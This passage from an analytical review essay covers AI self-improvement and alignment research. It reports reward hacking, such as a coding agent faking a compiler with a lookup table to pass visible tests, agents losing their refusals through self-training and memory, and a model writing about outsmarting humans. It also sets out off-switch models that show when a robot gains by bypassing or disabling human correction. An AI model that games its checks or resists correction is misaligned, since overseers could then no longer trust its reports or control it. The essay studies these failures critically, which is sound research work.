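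The argument here is plausible, but it assumes much of what it is meant to establish. The decline comes from $\eta$, which is an assumption about training, not a consequence of isolation. The theorem also applies only once the agents very rarely show some behaviour that people want fairly often, as when people want a refusal in 5 per cent of answers and the agents refuse in 0.1 per cent. It explains how a bad departure from human standards could get worse, but not why agents that started out well aligned would reach that point.

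The same reasoning applies to harmful behaviour. If an agent gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times, a training round of 1,000 examples has a 37 per cent chance of containing none, and by the same assumption harmful answers then become rarer. In the simplest case, where a model copies the frequencies in its latest sample exactly, the average probability of safe behaviour doesn't change. In any one run, though, chance moves the probability up or down until one kind of behaviour takes over. A model that starts out safe 95 per cent of the time has a 95 per cent chance of becoming always safe and a 5 per cent chance of becoming always unsafe. With 1,000 examples per round, this takes about 400 rounds on average. Wang and colleagues expect rare safe behaviour to vanish, which is probably right, but the same probably applies to rare unsafe behaviour.

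The measure also counts a loss of variety as a loss of safety. Agents that gave the same harmless answer to every request would be far from $q$, though few people would call them dangerous. The paper's analogy with thermodynamics, in which disorder must grow in a closed system, has the same problem, because endless repetition is highly ordered.

The title describes safety as "always vanishing", but the formal result is weaker. Under that result, isolated self-evolution "typically" moves towards degradation, and only if training reaches a stage where parts of the safe behaviour have become rare. The proof therefore shows one way safety can decline, but does not show that the decline is inevitable.

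### Twenty rounds without correction

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment with two systems of agents based on Qwen3-8B, an open model. In the first, a questioner wrote problems, a solver learned from them by reinforcement learning, and the results were used to update the questioner. In the second, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in a memory. Each system ran for 20 rounds.

After each round, Wang and colleagues measured how the agents responded to 50 harmful requests under a standard attack, with harm scored from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). In the reinforcement-learning system, the score rose from 3.6 to 4.1 and the attack succeeded increasingly often. The agents also became less accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions in subjects such as health, law and finance. In the memory-based system, resistance to the attack declined more slowly but truthfulness fell more steeply.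 The researchers suggest that the agents' summaries repeated and reinforced one another's factual mistakes.

The decline was fairly steady and appeared in both systems and on both tests, so it is unlikely to be pure noise. But the experiment can't show that isolation caused it, because neither system received correction from people. The most useful comparison would have been a third system that trained for just as long but received some human feedback on safety. Another useful comparison would have been the same model trained on ordinary human-written questions. Wang and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues, who found that further training can weaken a model's safety even when its users don't intend this, so perhaps any 20 rounds of training that ignored safety would have had a similar effect.

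Before self-training began, the model's average score was 3.6 out of 5, which means it was already giving quite harmful answers under attack. The experiment therefore followed a weakly protected model as its protection weakened further. It also tested a different process from the theorem, in which agents simply imitate samples of their own text, because one system in the experiment pursued a reward and the other accumulated notes.

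### Moltbook as a case report

The other evidence comes from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Wang and colleagues treat it as a closed community and describe several worrying exchanges. Agents adopted an invented religion, Crustafarianism, and wrote scriptures for it. An account called WinWard urged machines to escape human control, and others applauded. In a thread about destroying civilisation, some agents added details where one would have expected them to refuse. Another agent answered an extreme post with the same bland compliment several times in a row.

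This is useful as a case report because it shows what agents can do when they respond mainly to each other. It doesn't support the trilemma, because Moltbook wasn't isolated from people. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts operating the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that the news site 404 Media found a flaw that let people post as any agent.

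Li tried to separate human from automated activity by timing. Agents on the site normally woke up at regular intervals of four hours or more, so a person who told one to post immediately would make its timing less regular. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Li counted a result below 0.5 as autonomous and one above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent counted as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

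Two of Wang and colleagues' cases may reflect human involvement. The first account to post about Crustafarianism did so at irregular intervals, and the topic's share of posts fell from 0.51 to 0.18 per cent after a 44-hour shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents. WinWard was one of four accounts that produced about a third of all comments, almost all of them on a single day. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts, although their comments varied more than this would suggest.

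The percentages are rough. Irregular posting can have other causes, such as unreliable hardware, and Li found no link between timing and either promotional content or the characteristics of the owners' accounts. Li also gives two incompatible accounts of the shutdown. In one passage, human-operated agents return first because the others had to wait for their owners. In another, the regular agents resume before people do. But the evidence that people could and did intervene doesn't depend on these figures.

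Moltbook also involves a different process from the one in the theorem. The agents read and replied to each other's posts, whereas the theorem concerns models whose parameters change when they train on their own output. A model can be drawn into a strange conversation and behave normally in the next one, because the conversation doesn't change its parameters.

### Safety loss in agents that learn from experience

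Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had already gathered broader evidence in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, where they compared the safety of agents before and after the agents improved themselves. The agents did this by training on tasks they generated, storing past experience, building tools or rearranging the steps of their own work. The models ranged from 7 billion to 480 billion parameters.

Every tested model that trained on data it had generated itself became less safe, even when the data contained nothing openly harmful. When Shao and colleagues ran one of these training methods for 200 steps and tested the model every 10 steps, its safety declined gradually. An agent that learned to operate a computer from self-generated data stopped refusing harmful instructions and was no longer cautious about fraudulent websites.

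Stored experience and rearranged steps can have similar effects without changing the model's parameters. The table shows how two agents responded to requests for harmful code. The last column shows their responses after researchers told the first agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, and the second to pay attention to safety when it combined answers.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the added instruction |
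|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of past coding strategies | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Order and combination of steps | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

In the new arrangement of steps, which looked harmless, the agent wrote three solutions and selected one. It tended to select the most detailed, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous.

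This second agent received outside feedback on whether its programs worked when run. The feedback helped it write better code but didn't cover which requests to refuse. So safety can decline even when a system isn't completely isolated, if the feedback covers only performance. The trilemma is less useful here than the more ordinary explanation that training and selection improve whatever they measure and may damage other behavior.

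In another experiment, the outside feedback itself caused the bad behaviour. Shao and colleagues gave agents a history of past customers and their ratings, then a new request. A customer-service agent that had seen refunds followed by high ratings offered refunds that nobody had asked for. In a medical example, the agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. On average, agents given the history behaved badly in 71.8 per cent of cases, while agents without it never did. Telling agents not to follow past experience blindly reduced the rate to 51.4 per cent.

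Safety sometimes declined suddenly. In a 100-round simulation, a service agent remained safe until it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which its safety collapsed. Occasional checks could easily miss such a failure.

Repair is possible but incomplete. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its rate before self-training. Developers can reverse the damage in the table by deleting a bad memory or restoring an old arrangement of steps, but they can reverse changes to a model's parameters only if someone has kept a copy. Wang and colleagues also suggest filters, added outside data, forgetting and human review, but report no experiments on them.

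### When AI does the safety research

Laboratories could also automate safety work. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve several safety benchmarks at once without making the model much less capable. Their best methods significantly reduced each failure. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not worked on, to audits conducted as long conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

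The researchers also asked 28 experienced people to design methods for the same benchmarks, giving each person up to eight hours. The best automated methods beat theirs, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve the results further. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because each person submitted a single design while the agents could search for methods that scored well. Still, this is strong evidence that AI can do useful safety work once somebody has defined the failure and built a test for it, as people had done here.

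Not all safety research has a benchmark score for an agent to raise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research involves important "fuzzy" tasks, many of which are hard to supervise. Automated researchers could then produce convincing work with serious errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, even if no system is attempting sabotage. Checking the work with a second AI would help only if it didn't make the same mistakes. On this account, the danger is that a laboratory would release a misaligned model because it was confident it had solved the problem, whereas researchers who knew they had no solution would know not to proceed.

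## Rewards checked by a procedure outside the model

For some kinds of work, a program can test the result, so mistakes that look convincing are usually caught. A *verifier* is a procedure that checks an output, for example by running code, evaluating an expression or following each step of a proof. If a system cannot alter its verifier, it can invent its own practice tasks without also judging its own answers.

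### Why checking can be easier than solving

Suppose someone has to make 24 from the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 6, using each number once, with brackets and the four operations of arithmetic. The numbers can go in 24 orders, with 64 choices of operations and 5 ways to place the brackets. That gives 7,680 expressions, although many are equivalent. The obvious start is 6 × 4, but there is then no way to use up the 1 and the 3 without changing the total. The answer is

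$$6 \div (1 - 3 \div 4) = 24.$$

Checking the expression 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4) only requires confirming that each number appears once and working out that 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and 6 ÷ 0.25 = 24. With six numbers, there would be about 31 million expressions to search, but checking one would take only five operations.

He and colleagues give other examples of this gap. A formula for an integral can be very hard to find, but a computer can test a proposed one by comparing values at a few points. A proof may take mathematicians years to find, but a computer can check it mechanically if they write it in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Because a proof checker does not change when the model does, they expect such verifiers to support much longer training than confidence rewards, under which models tend to collapse.

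### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used this gap to train a language model on programming tasks that it invented. The same model acts as *proposer*, which sets tasks, and as *solver*, which attempts them. Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer sees a few earlier tasks and writes a different program, together with an input for it.
2. The computer runs the program. It rejects the task if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise it records the output as the correct answer.
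3. The solver receives part of the task and has to supply the rest.
4. The computer checks the solver's answer, and training updates the model in both roles.

For example, the proposer might write a program that squares a number and adds up the digits of the result, with 13 as the input. Since 13² is 169, the output is 16. The solver may have to predict this output, or it may be given the output and have to find an input that produces it. In the second case, the computer runs the program on the solver's answer instead of comparing that answer with 13, so 14 is also correct, because 14² is 196. In a third kind of task, the solver gets some inputs and outputs with a short description and has to write the program. Its program must also work on examples it wasn't given, which discourages writing one that only lists the given answers.

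The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on $\bar r$, the share of several attempts at the task in which the solver succeeds:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1, \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The proposer earns 0.75 for a task that the solver gets right in two attempts out of eight, and nothing for a task that the solver always or never gets right. The formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver can only just manage, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. The computer determines whether each attempt succeeded, but whether the task was worth setting depends only on the model's own success rate.

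The "zero" in the name refers to the lack of example tasks and answers. The researchers supplied only one, a program that returns its input unchanged, and even that was optional. But they started from models already trained on large amounts of human text and code, and they chose the three kinds of task and wrote the prompts.

The results were strong for a method with so little human input. A coding version of Qwen2.5-7B improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on a combined score for programming and mathematics, while the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems scored 48.6. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although it trained only on programming problems, but three of the models trained directly on mathematics scored higher. Larger models gained more, but Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from an existing method that used human-selected problems.

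Learning to set better tasks contributed little to the improvement. A general 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.8 before training, 45.4 when Zhao and colleagues rewarded it only for solving tasks, and 46.8 when they also rewarded it for setting them. Most of the benefit seems to have come from practising on reliably marked tasks.

The researchers also reported a safety concern they call the "uh-oh moment". The Llama model sometimes wrote disturbing passages while reasoning, including one about how to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A few examples can't show whether the training made such passages more common. The reward depended only on the answer and its format, so it did not penalize them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the method still needs oversight, even though it needs fewer people to write tasks.

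### Who did the checking in the Countdown experiment

He et al. tested a verifier on Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles like the one above. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and kept another 1,000 for testing. The reward came from the model itself, although they present the experiment as a case study of external rewards. After writing an expression, the model received a second prompt listing things to check, such as whether the expression used every number once and reached the target. Its answer, true or false, was the reward.

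A program also scored every expression. The researchers used these scores to track the model's real progress and to train another copy for comparison. Their description of the set-up is slightly ambiguous, but they measured *reward accuracy*, the share of rewards that matched the program's scores. If the program had supplied the rewards, there would have been no errors to measure, so the model was rewarding itself, on a task where answers are easy to check.

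Reward accuracy fell at around step 200, which He and colleagues interpret as the model trying to exploit its own checking. It then recovered and settled above 0.5, while the true score kept rising. Both models also did much better than copies trained on an entropy-based reward. These results are encouraging because the model could have earned the maximum reward by approving everything. But a reward accuracy just over 0.5 is not impressive in itself, since a coin toss would match the program half the time.

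Zhou's judge, by contrast, became reliable only when it had to solve each problem and write down its own answer before judging. A Countdown judge only has to evaluate the expression it is given, which may be why the model's checking recovered.

The checking also depended on the wording of the prompt. The smaller base model learned with only one of two prompts, the one with instructions not to look for its own solution and to reject anything that wasn't a valid expression. A version of that model trained to follow instructions learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60 per cent to more than 80. A program that evaluates arithmetic doesn't depend on a prompt. The argument that verifiers stay reliable as models improve therefore applies fully to the scoring program, but only partly to the reward in this experiment.

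### Tasks that teach nothing

A system that sets its own tasks can earn reward by setting bad ones. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, studied this in a set-up based on Absolute Zero, in which Qwen3-4B-Base wrote Python programs and predicted their output. They separately varied the source of the rewards and a filter that admitted a program to the training set only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. The rewards came either from running the program or from the model itself, whose solver received more when its attempts agreed. They repeated the experiment in a toy language whose valid programs always produce exactly one whole number. The table shows accuracy on held-out tasks.

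| Filter on tasks | Source of the rewards | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 14% | 53% |
| On | Running the program | 71% | 61% |
| On | The model itself | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Running the program | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | The model itself | 0.7% | 18% |

Without the filter, even rewards based on running the program failed in Python. The proposer increasingly wrote programs whose output could change from run to run. For example, a program that prints an unordered set of words may list them differently each time. The recorded answer is only one of the possible outputs, so a solver that understands the program perfectly can still be marked wrong. The same reward did little harm in the toy language, which doesn't allow such programs. Rewarding agreement failed in both languages, because the solver learned to give the same answer every time whether or not it was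 right.

Pu and colleagues conclude that the choice of data matters more for stability than the choice of reward. Their results fit that conclusion, but their runs lasted at most 700 steps. In the experiments on majority voting, the most stable run took about 1,000 steps to collapse, so the agreement reward might have failed in longer runs.

The filter had to be strict. When it let through 40 per cent of the bad programs, accuracy at predicting outputs fell to 0.4 per cent. The average over a broader set of tests was still slightly higher than before training, so anyone looking only at that would have missed the failure. When the filter let no bad programs through, training remained stable but eventually stopped making progress. By then, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's tasks were entering the training set. Among other remedies, Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from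 outside.

Tasks can also be well defined and still be useless. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a solver model to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean. For each theorem the solver hadn't yet proved, a proposer wrote an easier, related one for it to practise on. When the proposer's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, it began writing long statements of the form "A or B or C". These made up more than 80 per cent of its output, compared with less than 10 per cent of the original theorems, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. Lean checked every proof correctly, and the solver had more theorems to practise on than before, but it proved fewer of the original ones.

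To prevent this, Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the *guide*, a fixed copy of the model that scored each invented theorem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's theorems then stayed about as simple as the originals. The estimated share of theorems that the solver would eventually prove rose from 65.5 to 67.1 per cent, a small gain given that such estimates varied by about 1.1 points. Giving the proposer the unproved theorems to work from had a larger effect. With neither those theorems nor the guide, it produced many difficult problems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary training on the original theorems. The guide relied on human judgement, because the researchers had read many invented theorems, identified their faults and rewritten the guide's instructions to penalise them.

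### Passing the tests without doing the job

Even when people choose the task, the verifier may cover only part of it. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 study by the company Weco AI, tested agents that repeatedly edit a piece of code, rather than their own parameters, and keep the versions that score well. The agents had access to one set of tests, while the researchers kept a more realistic set hidden.

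On 43 tasks, the agents had to speed up a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The visible test measured the program's speed in isolation, while the hidden test measured the speed of a full neural-network training run that used it. In 73.8 per cent of cases, the visible score improved but the hidden one didn't. The figure was 46.8 per cent on ten problems about scheduling, packing and similar puzzles, where the hidden tests covered more cases than the visible ones. The gap between the success rates on visible and hidden tests grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

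Some edits cheated by exploiting the test, for instance by making a program work only for a narrow range of inputs. The study also counts it as reward hacking when a program really does run faster but makes no measurable difference to a large system. That isn't cheating, but it fits the broad definition of reward hacking used here.

The researchers also asked the agents to review their own work for signs of reward hacking. When the agents did this after every improvement in the visible score, the rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5 to 59.1 per cent on the graphics tasks but rose from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent on the other problems.

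The same team built a larger test, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), with 30 tasks ranging from a small file reader to an operating system. (This is a different Zhao from the first author of *Absolute Zero*.) Agents could see tests of individual features, but not tests that combined those features. One agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. Instead, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a table and looked them up. This passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones, but the search procedure discarded it because its visible score was lower.

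Such blatant tricks were rare. More often, a program's features worked individually but not together. Showing the agents harder tests narrowed the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests from 35 to 9 points for a database, but widened it by 25 points for the compiler. Stronger models had smaller gaps.

Some evidence also suggests that the problem can shrink as agents develop. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), researchers selected successive agents by a numerical grade as the agents rewrote the software around their models. Later agents hacked the reward less often on graphics-chip tasks that had played no part in the selection, though the study could not identify which changes were responsible. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that a language model acting as judge was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating, and that hidden tests added little.

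### Checking an answer and choosing the question

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read line by line, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Checks like these can verify far more than people could judge by reading.

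But Lean checks only that a proof is valid for a particular formal statement. People have to make sure that the statement means what they intended. This is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is short and mathematicians have understood it for a long time. Translation errors can occur even in ordinary mathematics. Bailey and colleagues began with 5,000 problems that software had translated into Lean, and dropped about a third because another language model judged that translation errors had made them impossible to prove. An error that made a problem easy to prove would be harder to notice, because Lean would accept the proof.

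Software tests can also be correct but incomplete. *SpecBench* includes a case study of a compiler that Claude wrote under continuous human supervision. The compiler passed a respected suite of more than 900 test programs, but only 83.3 per cent of the researchers' hidden tests. Nearly all of its failures came from accepting invalid code that a compiler should reject, such as an instruction that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. The suite contained only valid programs, so it didn't test whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

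A system that sets its own tasks faces this problem with each new task. In Lean, each new theorem comes with its own check, so the proposer needs to write only the theorem. Bailey and colleagues point out that in other fields the proposer would also have to create the reward. In programming, for example, it could write both a problem and its tests. If those tests are lenient or check the wrong thing, the system again controls what counts as success, even though a computer runs the tests.

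### Goals without a check

Research on self-play, in which models set and solve their own tasks, has concentrated on areas where a procedure outside the model can check solutions. The survey *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) found that most studies concern tasks such as mathematics and programming, and few concern creative writing or scientific hypotheses, where quality is partly subjective and has several dimensions. Another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), notes that when a language model judges such tasks, the judge's competence limits the quality of the reward.

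Some of these areas may be partly checkable. He and colleagues describe methods that hide part of an existing text and reward a model for predicting it, so any document can supply both questions and answers. The reward then comes from outside the model, and the approach works on almost any subject. However, the model is judged against what somebody wrote, which may be wrong.

A simulator can check whether a robot's plan works only to the extent that the simulated world behaves like the real one. Other goals concern what a system must never do. Tests can reveal that a customer-service agent has deceived someone, but passing any number of them doesn't guarantee that it never will. Still other goals depend on how a person reacts to the result. A program can confirm that a letter of complaint is under 300 words and mentions the broken kettle, but the customer has to decide whether it says what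 they wanted to say.

Bailey and colleagues are optimistic that checking may not need to be perfect, since people often learn from problems they set themselves and can only partly check. The Countdown experiment offers some support, because the model kept improving even though its verdicts were often unreliable. But the researchers needed a program that evaluated the expressions to know that the model was improving.

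## Objectives that people supply and correct

People have to supply the standard for goals that no program can check, such as writing a satisfying letter of complaint, and they need to be able to correct a system that has misunderstood that standard.

An *assistance game* is a mathematical model of a person and a machine that share one reward, although only the person knows what it depends on. If $\theta$ stands for what the person wants, both try to maximise

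$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big],$$

where $H$ is the person and $R$ the machine. The person can choose actions in the light of $\theta$. The machine has to infer it from what the person does. If a robot helping to lay a table sees its owner put out soup spoons, it might fetch bowls, and if the owner puts the bowls back, that is evidence too.

### The off switch

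*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when such a machine would let a person switch it off. In the paper's model, a robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, which stands for any way of bypassing the person, such as disabling the switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

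Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the person and 0.4 to it being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the person knows whether the action is good or bad, they will allow it only if it is good, so waiting for their decision has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

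In general, if $U$ is the action's value to the person, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\}.$$

In the example this is the smaller of 6 and 8. With a person who always chooses correctly, $\Delta$ is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This robot has a reason to accept a correction because it learns from being stopped that the action was bad, whereas the realistic chess agent judged the correction by a fixed objective and so had a reason to block it.

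### When deferring stops paying

The result depends on how sure the robot is and how reliable the person is. The table varies the robot's confidence and keeps the values at +10 and −20. The last column assumes the person makes mistakes equally often in both directions.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for someone who never errs | Error rate above which waiting no longer pays |
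|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is 99 per cent sure will therefore bypass a person who makes the wrong choice more than about one time in fifty. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

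Mistakes do less damage if people mostly make them when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the person allow the action with probability

$$\pi^H(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person. With $\beta = 5$, the person in the original example allows the good action 88 per cent of the time and the bad one only 2 per cent of the time, so waiting is still worth about 5.1.

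Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant that is 90 per cent sure Alice will like an expensive hotel. The hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking at once is worth 40, while asking her and obeying the answer is worth 40.5. The answer could be misleading, because the assistant might mishear Alice or she might be lying, perhaps to herself. If the chance of this is above about 1.2 per cent, the assistant does better to book at once than to ask and obey. It would still like to hear what she says, because free information doesn't make a rational agent's decisions worse on average, but it has no reason to promise to obey. Neth adds that an agent may not even want to listen if it gives extra weight to the worst case or doubts whether it will reason correctly about what it hears.

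Designers could make the robot less certain than the evidence warrants, so that it defers more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that this makes it less useful, and that the loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

Another objection is that as a machine learns more about what people want, it has less reason to let them correct it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The usual reply is that a machine with nothing left to learn about what people want also needs little correction. That reply is fair if the machine's model of people is right, but a machine with a wrong model can become very sure that people want something they don't.

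Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only of the colour. It might ask about colours forever without considering that people don't want the paperclips. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) uses the original name for this kind of assistance game, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It constructs cases in which a programmer's error in the set of possible reward functions removes the AI's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey recommends looking for systems that obey as long as one small, verified component works, even if the rest of the model is wrong.

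*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection. If some human values can't be traded off against each other on a single scale, no true $\theta$ exists for the machine to find. A machine that is uncertain only about which utility function a person has doesn't account for the possibility that the person may not have one.

### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a person wants to delete some files, and only the person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has code that works on one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

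| The person's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the best joint plan sometimes has the assistant act without asking, even when the person makes no mistakes and wants exactly what the assistant wants.

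The assistant could solve this by telling the person which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring is again optimal. But they also show that allowing limited communication, or giving the person more information, can make the assistant defer less. This complicates oversight of very capable systems, which may know far more than they can explain.

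### Assistants that have to work out the goal

For years researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one in the video game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, where an assistant helps a person build a house from a blueprint that only the person can see. A standard learning method produced an assistant that did almost nothing, apparently because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and reduced its reward. The paper's new method learns to predict the goal and the person's next actions, then uses those predictions to plan.

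Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with a simulated person based on recordings of five people. The assistant placed 26 per cent of the house and reduced the simulated person's actions from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate a human expert placed 3 per cent. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed that the assistant often removed the other misplaced blocks after they broke one or two.

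This is good evidence that a machine can learn from corrections in a fairly complicated setting. It doesn't show where the reward should come from when nobody has a blueprint, because the researchers scored every action against the true goal during training. They suggest that for language models, another model could judge whether the assistant completed the task. That judge would see a description of the task, which might make it harder to fool than the user, but the experiments on self-grading show how easily a model can learn to write convincing wrong answers. The Minecraft study also didn't test whether the assistant would let anyone switch it off.

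*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the idea to conversation, treating a chat as an assistance game in which the assistant can ask clarifying questions. The paper uses a language model to play the user and gives the assistant a different model of that user, because a real assistant wouldn't have a perfect one either. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identify games that a machine can solve exactly after seeing one action, provided the person chooses that action to be informative. They tested this on a simple block-building task.

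An assistant could also avoid guessing the person's goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains an assistant to write only text that a language model can easily predict, such as routine code, and to leave important design decisions to the person. This is a version of empowerment based on the person's choices rather than the machine's.

### A reward that the user adjusts

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton propose to let the user's reactions revise the formula for the reward, as in their example of the fitness assistant. In the simplest version,

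$$r_t = \sum_i w_i\, x_{i,t},$$

where the $x_i$ are the measured signals and a neural network chooses the weights $w_i$. The agent learns to increase $r$, while the network learns to choose weights that leave the user satisfied. If a user who asked to get fitter complains of exhaustion, the weight on steps might fall and the weight on sleep rise. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback can steer a large amount of independent learning in this way. In a footnote, they say that one could also treat the feedback as the agent's overall objective and $r$ as an intrinsic reward that serves it.

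Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of reinforcement-learning agents, argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that this leaves the main problem unsolved. He points out that an agent can increase a step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward doesn't help, because a capable enough agent can also pressure the user into giving good feedback, which makes the process "riggable" in the terms of reward-learning theory. If every available set of weights rewards something dangerous, any method for choosing among them will choose a dangerous one.

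Byrnes also describes a failure that can occur even with a good reward function. Many agents choose plans using a learned estimate of future reward, and the estimate may be wrong about situations they haven't encountered. His example is a person who refuses an addictive drug because they expect taking it to be bad, and so never finds out how rewarding it would be. An agent might avoid a correction in the same way, and its developers would then have no chance to update the estimate.

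Developers deal with such problems today by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes accepts that this works and expects it to keep working for some time. He argues that it will fail once an agent can plan well enough to treat the developers' intervention as another obstacle. Until then the method will produce better and better products, so commercial success won't show whether anyone has solved the problem.

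In a DeepMind podcast, Silver said that a system whose overall goal was human well-being, and which understood people's signs of distress, would change its reward as soon as it began to cause distress. He added that the question needed an enormous amount of research. Byrnes answers that an agent rewarded for fewer signs of distress could suppress the signs.

A commenter on the post makes a more promising argument that reward hacking may have to be largely solved before agents become extremely capable, because an agent that keeps cheating never learns the real skill. The coding experiments lend this some support, since the agents that exploited their visible tests produced worse programs. But a company can also withhold the reward until it has confirmed that a program works. That would make the agent better at programming without showing much about how it would behave if it could prevent the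 company from checking.

Byrnes's case against the proposal as a complete solution seems strong, though Silver and Sutton present the proposal only as a sketch. He also predicts that such agents would be callously indifferent to people unless someone invents a better reward function. He bases this prediction on how the algorithms work, and nobody has built the system that would test it.

Silver's best-known research since then concerns how agents learn rather than what goals they should have. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, a 2025 *Nature* paper that Silver co-wrote, describes a learning rule that a computer found by training many agents on many tasks. The rule outperformed hand-designed rules on Atari games, but the rewards still came from the games. Sutton has mostly questioned the worry itself. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he suggests that people may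 be projecting their fear of an unknown "other" onto AIs that don't exist yet.

### Learning from approval

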